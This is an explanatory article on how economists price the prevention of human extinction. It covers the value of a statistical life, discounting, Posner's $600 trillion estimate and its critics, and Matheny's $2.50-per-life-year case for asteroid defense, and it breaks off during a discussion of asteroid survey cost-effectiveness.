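# The monetary value of preventing human extinction: Posner, Matheny and later estimates

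## How economists price the risk of death and the distant future

Since the early 2000s, a small number of economists and legal scholars have tried to estimate how much it is worth paying to reduce the risk of human extinction from dangers such as asteroid impacts, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. The question has practical importance because money spent on watching for asteroids can't be spent on hospitals. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, estimated in 2004 that human extinction would cost $600 trillion. Three years later, the researcher Jason Matheny estimated that asteroid defense could save life-years for $2.50 each, where a life-year is one year lived by one person. Both used methods that governments already use to decide whether a guardrail or a smokestack filter is worth its price.

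### The value of a statistical life

Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and that each would pay up to $1,000 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay up to $10 million to prevent an average of one death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, or VSL. It equals each person's maximum payment, known as their willingness to pay, divided by the reduction in risk: $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million.

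The term "value of a statistical life" (VSL) is easily misunderstood. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a question-and-answer page last updated in January 2026, that the VSL does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The agency has proposed calling it the "value of mortality risk reduction" and expressing it in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of death. In those units, the $10 million above becomes $10.

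The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a rate of exchange between money and small risks of death, and it doesn't hold for large ones. Most people who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk could not pay $5 million to remove a 1-in-2 risk. Similarly, valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each gives $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world economy produces in a year. Nobody could pay that sum, but it can still be used to calculate the value of a small change in the probability of extinction, because each person's risk also changes by only a small amount.

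Most of the evidence on the value of a statistical life (VSL) comes from wages. Economists compare the pay of workers in dangerous jobs with that of similar workers in safer ones and treat the difference as the price of the extra risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) explains in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* that if workers who face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death generally receive an extra $600 a year, their VSL is $6 million. Purchases of smoke detectors and car safety options provide similar evidence. Where no market exists, researchers use surveys to ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk.

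Estimates from these methods vary widely. In its guidelines for economic analysis, EPA (2024) bases its official figure on 26 estimates, 21 from labor markets and five from surveys, ranging from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars. The agency fits a statistical curve to them and takes the mean, $10.7 million, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million. All 26 estimates date from 1974 to 1991, and EPA acknowledges that the wage studies may contain considerable measurement error and reflect obsolete preferences.

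Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, whose book *Priceless* Sunstein reviews, object that workers often know little about the hazards of their jobs and have few alternatives, so a low premium for danger need not reflect a free choice. Some studies have found that non-union workers receive little or nothing for extra risk, and that Black workers receive much less than white workers. Wage premiums therefore seem to reflect bargaining power as well as how much workers value safety. They also leave out concern for other people, since they compensate only for the risk to the worker. Extinction would kill the worker's children and friends too, which is a reason to think the standard VSL understates what people would pay to prevent it.

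Some estimates count life-years instead of lives. The usual conversion divides the VSL by the number of years a person has left to live. For someone with 40 years left, a VSL of $10 million comes to $250,000 per life-year, or about $430,000 if later years are discounted at 3%. This method assumes that every year of life has the same value. EPA does not recommend it because some empirical studies contradict assumptions of this kind. Counting life-years makes saving a 5-year-old worth many times as much as saving an 85-year-old, whereas counting lives values them equally.

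### Expected value and two kinds of analysis

A project that guards against an unlikely catastrophe will probably save nobody. Economists therefore use its expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For example, if a flood would kill all one million inhabitants of a city, a barrier that lowers the yearly chance of that flood from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 saves 200 lives a year in expectation. At $10 million per life, the benefit is $2 billion a year, so the barrier is worth building if it costs less than that.

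The method's weak point is the probability, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate, as insurers do with house fires. Carl Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, acknowledge this difficulty even for what they call global catastrophes, events that kill at least 5 billion people. They rely instead on near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical models and trends in technology. They also point out that a rough figure is often enough, since many precautions are worth their cost if the risk exceeds some low value. Sunstein is more cautious. He suggests that where regulators cannot assign probabilities at all, they might do well to drop the calculation and take steps to avoid the worst case.

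An analyst can compare an expected benefit with its cost in two ways. One is cost-benefit analysis, which expresses both in money. A project passes if its total benefits exceed its total costs, which means that the people who gain could in principle compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. The test doesn't require them to do so, and it ignores how benefits and costs fall on rich and poor. US agencies must do this analysis for every major regulation, roughly any rule that affects the economy by $100 million or more, although in practice the result is only one of several considerations. Posner's $600 trillion figure belongs to this kind of analysis because it puts a price on extinction itself.

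Cost-effectiveness analysis measures a benefit in its natural units, such as lives or life-years, and calculates the cost per unit. Sunstein cites studies in which some American regulations save a life for $100,000 or less while others spend tens of millions per life. Those figures are enough to conclude that money should move from the second group to the first, even without a monetary value for a life. Matheny's $2.50 per life-year is a result of this kind, and its significance comes from comparison with the cost of saving a life-year by other means. The method can rank projects, but judging whether even the best one is worth funding requires a monetary value for the benefit.

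### Discounting

Many of the benefits of preventing extinction lie far in the future, and economists count a future benefit for less than the same benefit today. The discount rate, *r*, is the yearly percentage by which they mark it down. A benefit *B* that arrives *t* years from now has a present value of

*B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

At a discount rate of 7%, which US agencies have long used, $1,000 in twenty years is worth about $260 today. Agencies apply the same formula to deaths, so preventing 1,000 fatal cancers twenty years from now counts as much as preventing about 260 today. Even at 3%, a billion deaths 500 years from now count about as much as 380 deaths this year.

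For a benefit that comes every year forever, starting a year from now, the present values form a series in which each term is smaller than the last by the same factor. The series has a simple sum:

*B* / *r*

At 5% interest, a $100 deposit pays $5 every year without running down, so $5 a year forever is worth $100 now. The same arithmetic applies to a benefit of one life-year per year, as when one person is always alive and a newborn replaces whoever dies. That endless stream is worth 100 life-years today at a discount rate of 1%, 33 at 3% and 20 at 5%. At 5%, the first century supplies more than 99% of the total. At zero, future life-years count as much as present ones, so the total keeps growing for as long as people exist.

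Whether to discount future lives is one of the oldest disputes in the field. Ackerman and Heinzerling object that lives, unlike money, can't be put in a bank to earn interest. The usual reply is that discounting costs but not lives would lead an analyst to recommend delaying a lifesaving program forever, because the money could always earn interest for another year and save more people later. This is a good argument for discounting lives when a program can wait, but it has less force for preventing extinction, because if extinction happened during the delay, there would be nobody left to spend the savings on.

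Not all the reasons for discounting money apply equally well to lives. People in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will mean less to them, but an extra year of life may not. If anything, richer people pay more for safety. EPA's guidelines therefore allow analysts to raise the VSL as incomes grow, which offsets part of the discount. If incomes and the VSL both grow by 2% a year, a 3% discount rate becomes about 1%, and the endless stream of life-years is again worth 100 instead of 33. EPA's range for the VSL's growth runs from as fast as incomes to less than a tenth as fast, and at the low end the offset almost vanishes.

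### The official figures in 2026

The highest current VSL on the agencies' own pages is from the Department of Transportation (DOT). Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective since March 20, 2026, sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. EPA still recommends the figure it adopted in 2000, adjusted for inflation to $7.4 million in 2006 dollars or $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. DOT's figure is higher partly because DOT also raises it as real incomes rise.

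Both agencies use a single figure for people of all ages. In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that instead valued risks to minors at twice the adult rate, or $26 million per statistical life. The commission withdrew the guidance on February 24 in a notice in the Federal Register (2026). It objected that the evidence rested on a handful of surveys and that the value of a person's safety would halve on their eighteenth birthday.

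Discount rates have changed more. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal regulation, sets them for other agencies in Circular A-4. The 2003 version prescribed two rates, 3% and 7%. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, an analysis of EPA's practice, links the 7% rate to investment and the 3% rate to consumption. In 2023 OMB replaced both with a default of 2%, which, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, declined gradually to 1.1% for effects in the distant future. An executive order of January 31, 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, instructed OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one. The reversal greatly lowers the value of an endless stream of benefits. One life-year a year forever is worth 50 life-years at 2%, 33 at 3% and 14 at 7%.

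The choice between the two restored discount rates, 3% and 7%, matters even over a few decades. EPA (2026) estimated that one provision of a pollution rule for gas turbines would save operators $53 million to $106 million at 3%, but only $21.5 million to $43 million at 7%. Most of the benefit is fuel saved over a turbine's 30-year life.

OMB publishes separate discount rates for cost-effectiveness analysis of federal programs. OMB (2026) bases them on the interest the government pays on its debt, and this year they run from 3.4% for three-year bonds to 4.1% for thirty-year bonds, not adjusted for inflation. *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) specifies that they do not apply to regulations or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

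In the turbine analysis, EPA also announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, saying that earlier estimates had given a false sense of precision. By EPA's own account, those benefits had made up most, if not all, of the monetized benefits of many air regulations. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong* disputes the decision and defends the older methods as peer-reviewed. The disagreement also matters for extinction, where the numbers are far less certain than for fine particles. If a benefit has no dollar value, it is left out of the total, and readers who look only at the total will assume it is zero.

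### Three choices

Putting a monetary value on preventing extinction requires deciding whose lives count, what each is worth, and how to discount the future. A national government might count only its own citizens, everyone now alive, or also the people who will be born only if humanity survives. Shulman and Thornley argue that the deaths of living people are reason enough for governments to spend much more on prevention than they do. Their case does not rely on the longtermist argument that the main reason to prevent extinction is that it would stop a vast number of future people from existing.

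The value assigned to each life depends on whose willingness to pay the analyst uses. An American value of a statistical life (VSL) reflects American incomes, and people in poor countries can pay far less for the same reduction in risk. Using local figures makes poor people's lives count for less, but applying the American figure everywhere overstates what they can pay.

The discount rate determines how much the value of preventing extinction depends on whether future people count. The table shows the present value, in life-years per person now alive, of saving only the living and of saving the living and all later generations. Everyone now alive is assumed to have 40 years left, and the population is assumed to stay the same size forever.

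| Discount rate | Living people only | Living people and all later generations |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 13.3 | 14.3 |
| 5% | 17.2 | 20 |
| 3% | 23.1 | 33.3 |
| 1% | 32.8 | 100 |
| 0% | 40 | no limit |

At a discount rate of 7%, counting every future generation adds only about 7% to the total value of preventing extinction. At 1% it triples the total, and at zero people alive today account for a vanishingly small share of it.

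## Posner's estimate that extinction would cost $600 trillion

Richard Posner, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, was one of the founders of law and economics, a movement that assesses legal rules by their costs and benefits. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) he argued that governments do too little about unlikely disasters that could end civilization or kill everyone. He concentrated on four: a large asteroid impact, a particle accelerator accident, abrupt climate change, and an attack with an engineered disease. According to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) long review of the book, Posner set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of further scientific advance.

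To compare such disasters with what governments spend on preventing them, Posner needed a price for extinction. His sum was short:

6 billion people × $50,000 per life × 2 = $600 trillion

The 6 billion were the people then alive, and the doubling stands for everyone who would never be born.

### Why $50,000 a life

Posner accepted the usual estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL), which he put at $4 million to $9 million, with an average of $7 million, according to *Anti-Prognostication*, Stone's 2005 review of the book. But he thought the average was misleading for extinction, because the underlying studies come from rich countries and cover no risks smaller than around 1 in 100,000, which is far larger than the yearly chance of a giant asteroid strike. He therefore cut the value of a life roughly a hundredfold for risks of death below one in a million.

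Even with a constant VSL of $7 million, a person pays less to remove a smaller risk, $7 for a risk of 1 in a million and 7 cents for 1 in 100 million. Posner also lowers the price per unit of risk, which reduces the 7 cents to a twentieth of a cent.

Parson finds none of Posner's reasons persuasive. Posner observed that studies of real choices leave out such tiny risks. Parson replies that they could hardly include them, since the sums would be a few dollars or less, and that a lack of evidence doesn't support a lower value. Posner also cited research in which people ignore very small risks, but he acknowledged that people tend to overestimate a small risk if it is unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded, and extinction is arguably all three. Finally, Posner reasoned by analogy that since people demand disproportionately more money to accept a large risk, they may demand disproportionately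 little to accept a tiny one. Parson answers that the models that explain the behavior at high risks also imply a constant value of life below some level of risk, typically about 1 in 1,000.

One of Posner's own formulas, which Stone reproduces, supports Parson here. It gives the value *v* to an average person of avoiding a risk *r*:

*v* = *r* / (1 − *r*)^10

Suppose the person wants $7,000 to accept a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, which implies a VSL of $7 million. Scaled to match, the formula gives about $7.2 million for one round of Russian roulette, a 1-in-6 risk, whereas simple proportion would give less than $1.2 million. For tiny risks, the formula's denominator is almost exactly 1, so the payment shrinks in proportion to the risk and the implied value of a life levels off at about $6.9 million, far above $50,000.

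According to the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, Posner conceded that the lower value had little theory behind it and that the public may be wrong to disregard unlikely risks. Posner assumed $50,000 a life to show that the case for precautions holds even at a very low value, and he described $600 trillion as a minimum. Valuing the 6 billion people then alive at $7 million each gives $42 quadrillion, and using Wiener's rough world average of $1.5 million gives $9 quadrillion.

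The $600 trillion is therefore a minimum, so it can show that a government spends too little on a risk, but not that it spends enough.

### Doubling for the unborn

Posner called the doubling "a crude adjustment", and he adopted it after finding problems with the alternatives. At a discount rate of 5%, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years, a comparison he took from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If every life until the Sun burns up the Earth counts equally, the present generation would have to sacrifice nearly all its welfare. Posner cited an estimate by the physicist Adrian Kent that 100 quadrillion people could live in that time. At $50,000 each, their lives would be worth about 8 million times as much as his $600 trillion. He left open how much the living should care about their remote descendants.

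The factor of 2 is close to what ordinary discounting would produce. If everyone alive has 40 years left and the population stays constant, a discount rate of about 1.75% makes all later generations together worth as much as the living.

Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich, in an essay that Afflictor excerpts, credit Posner with a much larger figure of $336 quadrillion, which they describe as the value of a life multiplied by an estimate of Earth's future population. Parson, Stone and Wiener all give $600 trillion.

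Stone wonders whether extinction would be a loss at all if everyone died at once and without warning, since nobody would remain to bear it. A VSL doesn't require survivors, because it measures what people alive now will pay to lower a risk.

### Asteroids and inverse cost-benefit analysis

For most of his catastrophes Posner had no reliable probability to multiply by the loss, so he worked backward. His inverse cost-benefit analysis divides the yearly spending on a risk, *E*, by the loss it threatens, *L*:

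implied probability = *E* / *L*

If the true yearly probability is well above the result, society is spending too little. Parson identifies this as a variant of the Hand rule, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 negligence case. Under that rule, people are liable for failing to take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm.

When Posner wrote, NASA was spending about $4 million a year on cataloguing asteroids near the Earth. Dividing that by $600 trillion gives an implied annual probability of extinction of about 1 in 150 million, which Parson rounds to 1 in 100 million. Asteroids 10 kilometers across, large enough to kill most or all people, strike once every 50 million to 100 million years. By this test the spending was about right, or at most three times too low. But this conclusion depends on the reduced value of life behind the $600 trillion figure. With a conventional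 value, the loss is a hundred times greater and $4 million looks far too low.

Posner then considered a 2-kilometer asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people. A British task force had put the yearly chance of such a disaster at 1 in 250,000. Because that chance is above his cutoff of one in a million, he valued each life at $2 million. He left out the doubling because humanity would survive. The loss comes to $3 quadrillion, and the implied probability is 1 in 750 million. The task force's estimate is 3,000 times higher.

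No plausible change in the value of life would close a gap that wide. Even at $50,000 a life, the spending would be 75 times too low. The smaller asteroid also causes more expected deaths among people now alive, at 6,000 a year against 60 to 120 for the larger one.

By Posner's figures, killing a quarter of humanity would cost $3 quadrillion, five times as much as killing everyone, because he lets the value of a life depend on the probability of the disaster. If the yearly risk of extinction were 2 in a million and each life counted for $2 million, the expected loss, with the doubling, would be $48 billion a year. If the risk then fell by just over half, to just under one in a million, the value of a life would drop to $50,000 and the expected loss would fall by nearly 99%, to about $600 million.

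Posner also seems to have applied the cutoff to the wrong probability. A VSL concerns each person's own risk of death. If an impact has a yearly chance of 1 in 250,000 and would kill one person in four, each person's yearly risk of dying from it is one in a million, which is exactly the cutoff.

### The Brookhaven collider

In 2000, Brookhaven National Laboratory began colliding gold nuclei in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that a collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could absorb one nucleus after another until the whole Earth became a ball about 100 meters across. Most experts consider this extremely unlikely on theoretical grounds.

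Posner wrote that nobody was spending anything to reduce this risk, so the inverse method would imply a probability of zero. He used an ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. The collider cost $600 million to build and $130 million a year to run, which comes to $1.7 billion over ten years at a discount rate of 3%. He estimated the benefits at $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion in total, for a net gain of $400 million.

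Posner then multiplied a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10 million by $600 trillion, which gave an expected loss of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the ten years. This turned the gain of $400 million into a loss of $100 million, and Posner concluded that the collider should close, at least temporarily.

Parson shows that other defensible numbers easily reverse the answer. The table shows the results for several of Parson's alternatives, plus one added here that leaves out people not yet born.

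| Yearly benefit | Yearly chance of disaster | Cost of extinction | Net value of the collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | none | not needed | +$0.4 billion |
| $250 million | 1 in 10 million | $600 trillion | −$0.1 billion |
| $250 million | 1 in 10 million | $300 trillion (living people only) | +$0.2 billion |
| $250 million | 1 in 500 million | $600 trillion | +$0.4 billion |
| $250 million | 1 in 500 million | $60 quadrillion (value of life 100 times higher) | −$0.6 billion |
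| $200 million | none | not needed | about 0 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 million | $600 trillion | +$6.3 billion |

The collider's benefits are as uncertain as its risk. Posner called his estimate of them a "wild guess" and later suggested that their true value might be near zero or even negative. Parson doubts that such calculations will ever settle the dispute. People on each side differ over how much danger the pursuit of knowledge can justify, and they are likely to choose their numbers after they have taken a side.

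A further problem is that even a very low probability of extinction allows many expected deaths. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined two teams of physicists' attempts to use astronomical evidence to set upper limits on the risk. The Moon, for example, has survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic-ray collisions, which would be unlikely if they readily made dangerous strangelets. One team concluded that the chance of a catastrophe over the collider's ten years was below 2 in 100 million, which several commentators found reassuring. Kent points out that, with 6 billion people at stake, this limit still allows 120 expected deaths. The other team's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000.

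Kent stresses that these are upper bounds, and the true risk may be lower by an unknown amount. Posner interpolated his 1 in 10 million between the two teams' figures, so his $500 million is closer to a maximum than to an expected value. A $100 million deficit calculated from it is a weak reason for closing a laboratory.

Kent nevertheless wants a much stricter standard than Posner's. He calculates that the yearly risk of catastrophe would have to be no higher than about 1 in 10^15 to match existing policy on radiation hazards, even with no value placed on future lives. If extinction would cost $600 trillion, as Posner estimates, a risk that small has an expected cost of 60 cents a year. The collider in Posner's analysis breaks even at a risk of about 1 in 12 million, so his test is about 80 million times more lenient than Kent's.

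It is also hard to find a neutral person to estimate the probability. The laboratory chose the four physicists who made its first safety assessment, and Posner noted that they arguably had career stakes in the collider's success. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, describes the same difficulty in lawsuits over CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which critics feared would create a black hole. According to Johnson, every potential expert witness either hopes for a career in physics or fears being killed by the black hole.

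### How much to spend, and on what

Parson's main technical objection is that inverse cost-benefit analysis compares total spending with total loss, whereas a sensible budget depends on how much risk the next dollar removes. The right amount to spend on even a terrible risk is zero if nothing can reduce it, and may be far below the expected loss if a cheap measure would eliminate it.

Let *P*(*E*) be the yearly probability of disaster when society spends *E*. The best budget minimizes spending plus expected loss, *E* + *P*(*E*) × *L*. At that point, one more dollar of spending lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Suppose that each 1% increase in spending lowers the probability by about *a*%, so that *P*(*E*) = *k* / *E*^*a* for some constant *k*. The best budget then satisfies

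*E* / *L* = *a* × *P*

Posner's test sets *E* / *L* equal to *P*, which is correct only if *a* is 1. If spending has little effect and *a* is 0.1, the best ratio of spending to loss is a tenth of the probability.

Parson is fairly tolerant of this flaw because Posner uses the test only to compare orders of magnitude. That defense works for the 2-kilometer asteroid, where $4 million was too little unless *a* is below about 1 in 3,000. It fails for the 10-kilometer asteroid, because the implied and estimated probabilities are within a factor of three and an *a* of 0.3 would reverse the answer.

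The defense is also weak for abrupt climate change. Posner put the American loss at $67 trillion and the spending at about $1.7 billion, which implies a probability of 1 in 39,000 (an arithmetic error in the book made it 1 in 388,000). Parson adds about $3 billion of spending on energy technology that Posner left out, assumes the disaster would happen a few decades later, and gets roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. That is within the range Parson considers realistic, so the spending may have been about right.

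Deciding what counts as spending can change the result just as much. For bioterrorism, Posner imagined an attack that kills 100 million Americans, valued each life at $7 million, and added other harms to reach $1 quadrillion, which is also more than his figure for everyone on Earth. He compared this with $2 billion a year of federal spending, for an implied probability of 1 in 500,000. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a report on one of his talks, objects that he ignored intelligence work, military operations and medical research. It guesses that including them all would give an implied probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The objection is sound, but the guess is generous, because it would require spending of between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year.

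Even when the test clearly favors doing more, it doesn't show which measures to take. The test works best for asteroids, because telescopes and rockets require little besides money. Protection against bioterrorism may require limits on research and civil liberties, and Parson notes that Posner abandons his framework when he discusses those limits. Precautions can also create new dangers. Wiener notes that trying to deflect an asteroid could break it into more pieces, each more likely to hit the Earth.

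Posner came closer to comparing particular measures in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), a later paper on tsunamis. He supposes that a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century, or 2,500 a year on average. Warning systems and public education would probably cost less than the losses they prevent. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but outside the most vulnerable areas it would probably cost more than it is worth.

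### Is the price arbitrary?

Mises Daily rejects the whole exercise, arguing that nobody can put a dollar value on such things, and calls the $600 trillion figure perhaps the greatest unintentional *reductio ad absurdum* of Chicago-style law and economics. Wiener is more sympathetic, but thinks the figure leaves out the difference in kind between losing many people and losing humanity. He calls it a "serious underestimate of infinity", a phrase Michael Toman applied to attempts to price all of nature's services.

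But an infinite price would be worse for making decisions, because any chance of extinction, however small, would then have an infinite expected cost. A government could no longer rank the risk from asteroids above the risk from strangelets. Wiener also sees this problem, and suggests judging cost-benefit analysis against the alternatives. Posner thought the main alternative, the precautionary principle, was too "squishy" to guide anyone.

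Posner offered no probability for abrupt climate change, and he conceded to his critics that cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes faces "a host of obstacles". He still found it "invaluable in cutting through the psychological and political fogs" around them. The asteroid calculation supports this view, since a 3,000-fold gap is hard to see without doing the arithmetic, but the collider calculation doesn't, because its result depends on guesses that nobody can check.

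More recent estimates of the danger also undermine Posner's value of $50,000 per life. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1-in-6 chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century, a category that includes the permanent collapse of civilization as well as extinction. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 550 a year. Even if extinction made up only a hundredth of that risk, its yearly probability would be about 18 times Posner's cutoff, so anyone who accepts Ord's estimate has no reason to cut the value of a life a hundredfold.

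## Matheny's estimate of $2.50 per life-year for asteroid defense

Posner had to put a monetary value on humanity before he could judge whether a precaution was worth its cost. Matheny needed no such value in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2007, because he calculated the cost of saving a year of human life by defending the Earth against asteroids. Health economists routinely compare treatments by their cost per life-year, and Matheny was then a health economist working on pandemics and biological weapons, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH*. A search of two research databases had found virtually nothing on the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction.

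### The calculation

Matheny assumed that, if no asteroid intervened, humanity would last as long as *Homo erectus*, an extinct relative that survived for about 1.8 million years. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, which leaves 1.6 million years. With a constant population of 10 billion, the future at stake is

1.6 million years × 10 billion people = 1.6 × 10^16 life-years

Matheny put the chance of an extinction-level impact, by an asteroid about 10 kilometers or more across, at one in a million this century. A $20 billion system for finding and deflecting asteroids would halve that chance, lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 2 million:

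1.6 × 10^16 life-years ÷ 2 million = 8 billion life-years

$20 billion ÷ 8 billion life-years = $2.50 per life-year

US health policy accepts costs of $100,000 per life-year, 40,000 times Matheny's $2.50. That threshold reflects what people will pay for their own health, but they may not pay as much for strangers born a million years from now.

The $2.50 is the cost of saving one life-year through asteroid defense, not an estimate of what humanity is worth. If better telescopes halved the cost of the system, the figure would drop to $1.25, but humanity's future would be worth just as much as before.

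With Matheny's cost, population and reduction in risk held fixed, the whole calculation reduces to

cost per life-year = $4 million / *T*

where *T* is the number of years humanity goes on to survive. If *T* is 1,000 years, a life-year costs $4,000. The cost reaches $100,000 only when *T* falls to 40 years, which is roughly how long the average person alive today has left. Asteroid defense therefore about breaks even by the health-policy standard when future generations count for nothing.

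Some evidence supports a large *T* if we count only natural dangers and not those that people create. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) infer from the long survival of the genus *Homo* that the yearly risk of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000. If the risk were exactly that, humanity would last another 870,000 years on average, and a life-year would cost $4.60.

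Asteroids suit the method because past impacts give some basis for estimating the risk. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* applies a similar calculation to engineered diseases, with 10^16 life-years at stake and a $250 billion program that cuts the risk by 1%. Three ways of estimating the risk give costs from about 12 cents to $1,600 per life-year. This range of more than 10,000 to 1 comes entirely from uncertainty about the risk.

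### Whether to discount future lives

Half of Matheny's 8 billion life-years lie more than 800,000 years away, so almost any discount rate would reduce their value to nearly zero. Matheny argued that none of the reasons economists give for discounting justifies valuing a future life less than a present one.

One reason for discounting is time preference, the wish to have good things sooner. People may care less about their own old age than about next year, but that gives them no obvious right to care less about somebody else's life because it comes later. This objection is strong in ethics but weaker within cost-benefit analysis, which takes the preferences of living people as they are. If those people care little about the year 800,000, an analyst who gives lives in that year full weight is overruling them.

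An extra dollar tends to mean less to richer people. This diminishing utility is a reason to discount money, but not necessarily years of life. Alexandrie and Eden point out in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective* that an economist can consistently discount future consumption for this reason while giving future welfare full weight. Their point applies to Matheny's estimate because he counts life-years rather than dollars of consumption.

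Uncertain survival is harder to dismiss as a reason for discounting. If humanity faces a constant yearly risk of dying out from other causes, that risk reduces the expected future exactly as a discount rate would. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year makes *T* about 1,000 years. Matheny's calculation already includes an estimate of how long humanity will last, so a separate discount for the same danger would count it twice. But this holds only if 1.6 million years is a fair average that allows for early extinction. *The discount rate is not zero*, an essay on an effective altruism website, derives a discount rate from the long-term risk of catastrophe and puts humanity's expected future at another 8,200 years. Using that figure instead of 1.6 million years, a life-year would cost about $490.

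The remaining reason to discount future lives is opportunity cost. At 3% interest, $20 billion grows to about $380 billion in a century, so spending it now means giving up that larger sum later. The most direct way to account for this is to consider what else the money could buy, now or later. Discounting future lives is a poor substitute, because only the money earns interest.

Matheny also calculated the cost for readers who discount anyway. The middle column, added here, shows how many years of survival remain after discounting.

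| Discount rate | Discounted years of survival | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 million | $2.50 |
| Weitzman's declining rate | about 28,400 | $140.65 |
| 1% | 100 | $40,000 |
| 3% | 33.3 | $120,000 |
| 5% | 20 | $200,000 |

At a 1% discount rate, ten billion life-years a year, continuing forever, have a present value of 10 billion ÷ 0.01, or 1 trillion life-years. Lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 2 million saves an expected 500,000 life-years. Dividing the $20 billion cost by 500,000 gives the $40,000 per life-year in the 1% row.

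Asteroid defense costs more than $100,000 per life-year at discount rates of 3% and 5%, so it fails Matheny's own test at those rates. The break-even rate is 2.5%. But the $100,000 threshold is low by the standards of US regulators. EPA's $10.7 million per statistical life, spread over 40 years discounted at 3%, comes to about $460,000 per life-year, and asteroid defense costs less than that at both 3% and 5%.

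The declining rate comes from the economist Martin Weitzman, who surveyed other economists and found wide disagreement about the right rate. When the rate is uncertain, the lowest plausible rates largely determine the value placed on the distant future, because high rates reduce that value to almost nothing. Weitzman's schedule starts at 4% and falls in steps to 1% for years 76 to 300, then to zero. Applying it to Matheny's numbers gives a cost of about $139, close to the published $140.65. If the rate stayed at 1% after year 300, a period for which nobody has any evidence on interest rates, the cost would be about $84,000.

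### The $16 billion to $32 billion claim

Matheny also claimed that spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defense would be justified even if humanity had only one generation left. Extinction-level impacts are too unlikely to justify spending that much to protect one generation. A risk of one in a million per century is 1 in 100 million per year, or about 66 expected deaths a year among the 6.6 billion people alive in 2007. At $4 million to $8 million per life, preventing those deaths would be worth $260 million to $530 million a year.

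The larger figure comes from the lawyers Gerrard and Barber (1997), in *Asteroids and Comets*, who counted smaller, more frequent impacts that most of humanity would survive. They used an astronomer's estimate that an asteroid or comet will kill a billion people four times in a million years, an average of 4,000 deaths a year. Valuing each life at $4 million to $8 million, the annual loss is $16 billion to $32 billion.

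Even for the smaller impacts, the range is the value of removing the whole risk. A system that halved the risk would be worth half as much. Gerrard and Barber nevertheless presented the full amount as justified for detection alone, though it was more than a thousand times what astronomers were asking for. Advisers to NASA had proposed a survey with six telescopes for $50 million plus $10 million a year.

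Matheny's mistake about the source doesn't weaken the case for defense, because a system able to stop a 10-kilometer asteroid could presumably also stop a 1-kilometer one. If the $20 billion system also halved the 4,000 deaths a year, it would save 200,000 lives over the century at $100,000 each. With 40 years of life left per person, that is $2,500 per life-year, without counting future generations.

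More seriously, the defense could itself be dangerous. Gerrard and Barber supported detection but opposed building a deflection system before anyone had found a threat. They feared accidents and misuse, because in 1997 only nuclear explosives seemed able to move a large asteroid. They also cited the astronomer Carl Sagan's warning that a technology able to push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one toward it. Matheny's entire benefit is a reduction of 1 in 2 million in the risk of extinction this century, so there would be no benefit if keeping the system ready raised that risk by as much through sabotage or war.

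Waiting is reasonable for asteroids, since a good survey would probably give decades of warning, but it is risky for comets from the outer solar system, which astronomers may see only 250 to 500 days before impact.

### What the surveys have found

Astronomers have since tracked more than 95% of nearby asteroids at least 1 kilometer across, and very probably all of those at least 10 kilometers across, according to Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021). The total cost was about $600 million.

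The surveys removed no asteroids, but they showed that the known ones are not about to hit the Earth. Newberry values them by what they could have been expected to achieve beforehand:

cost per life saved = cost / (*P* × *D* × *A*)

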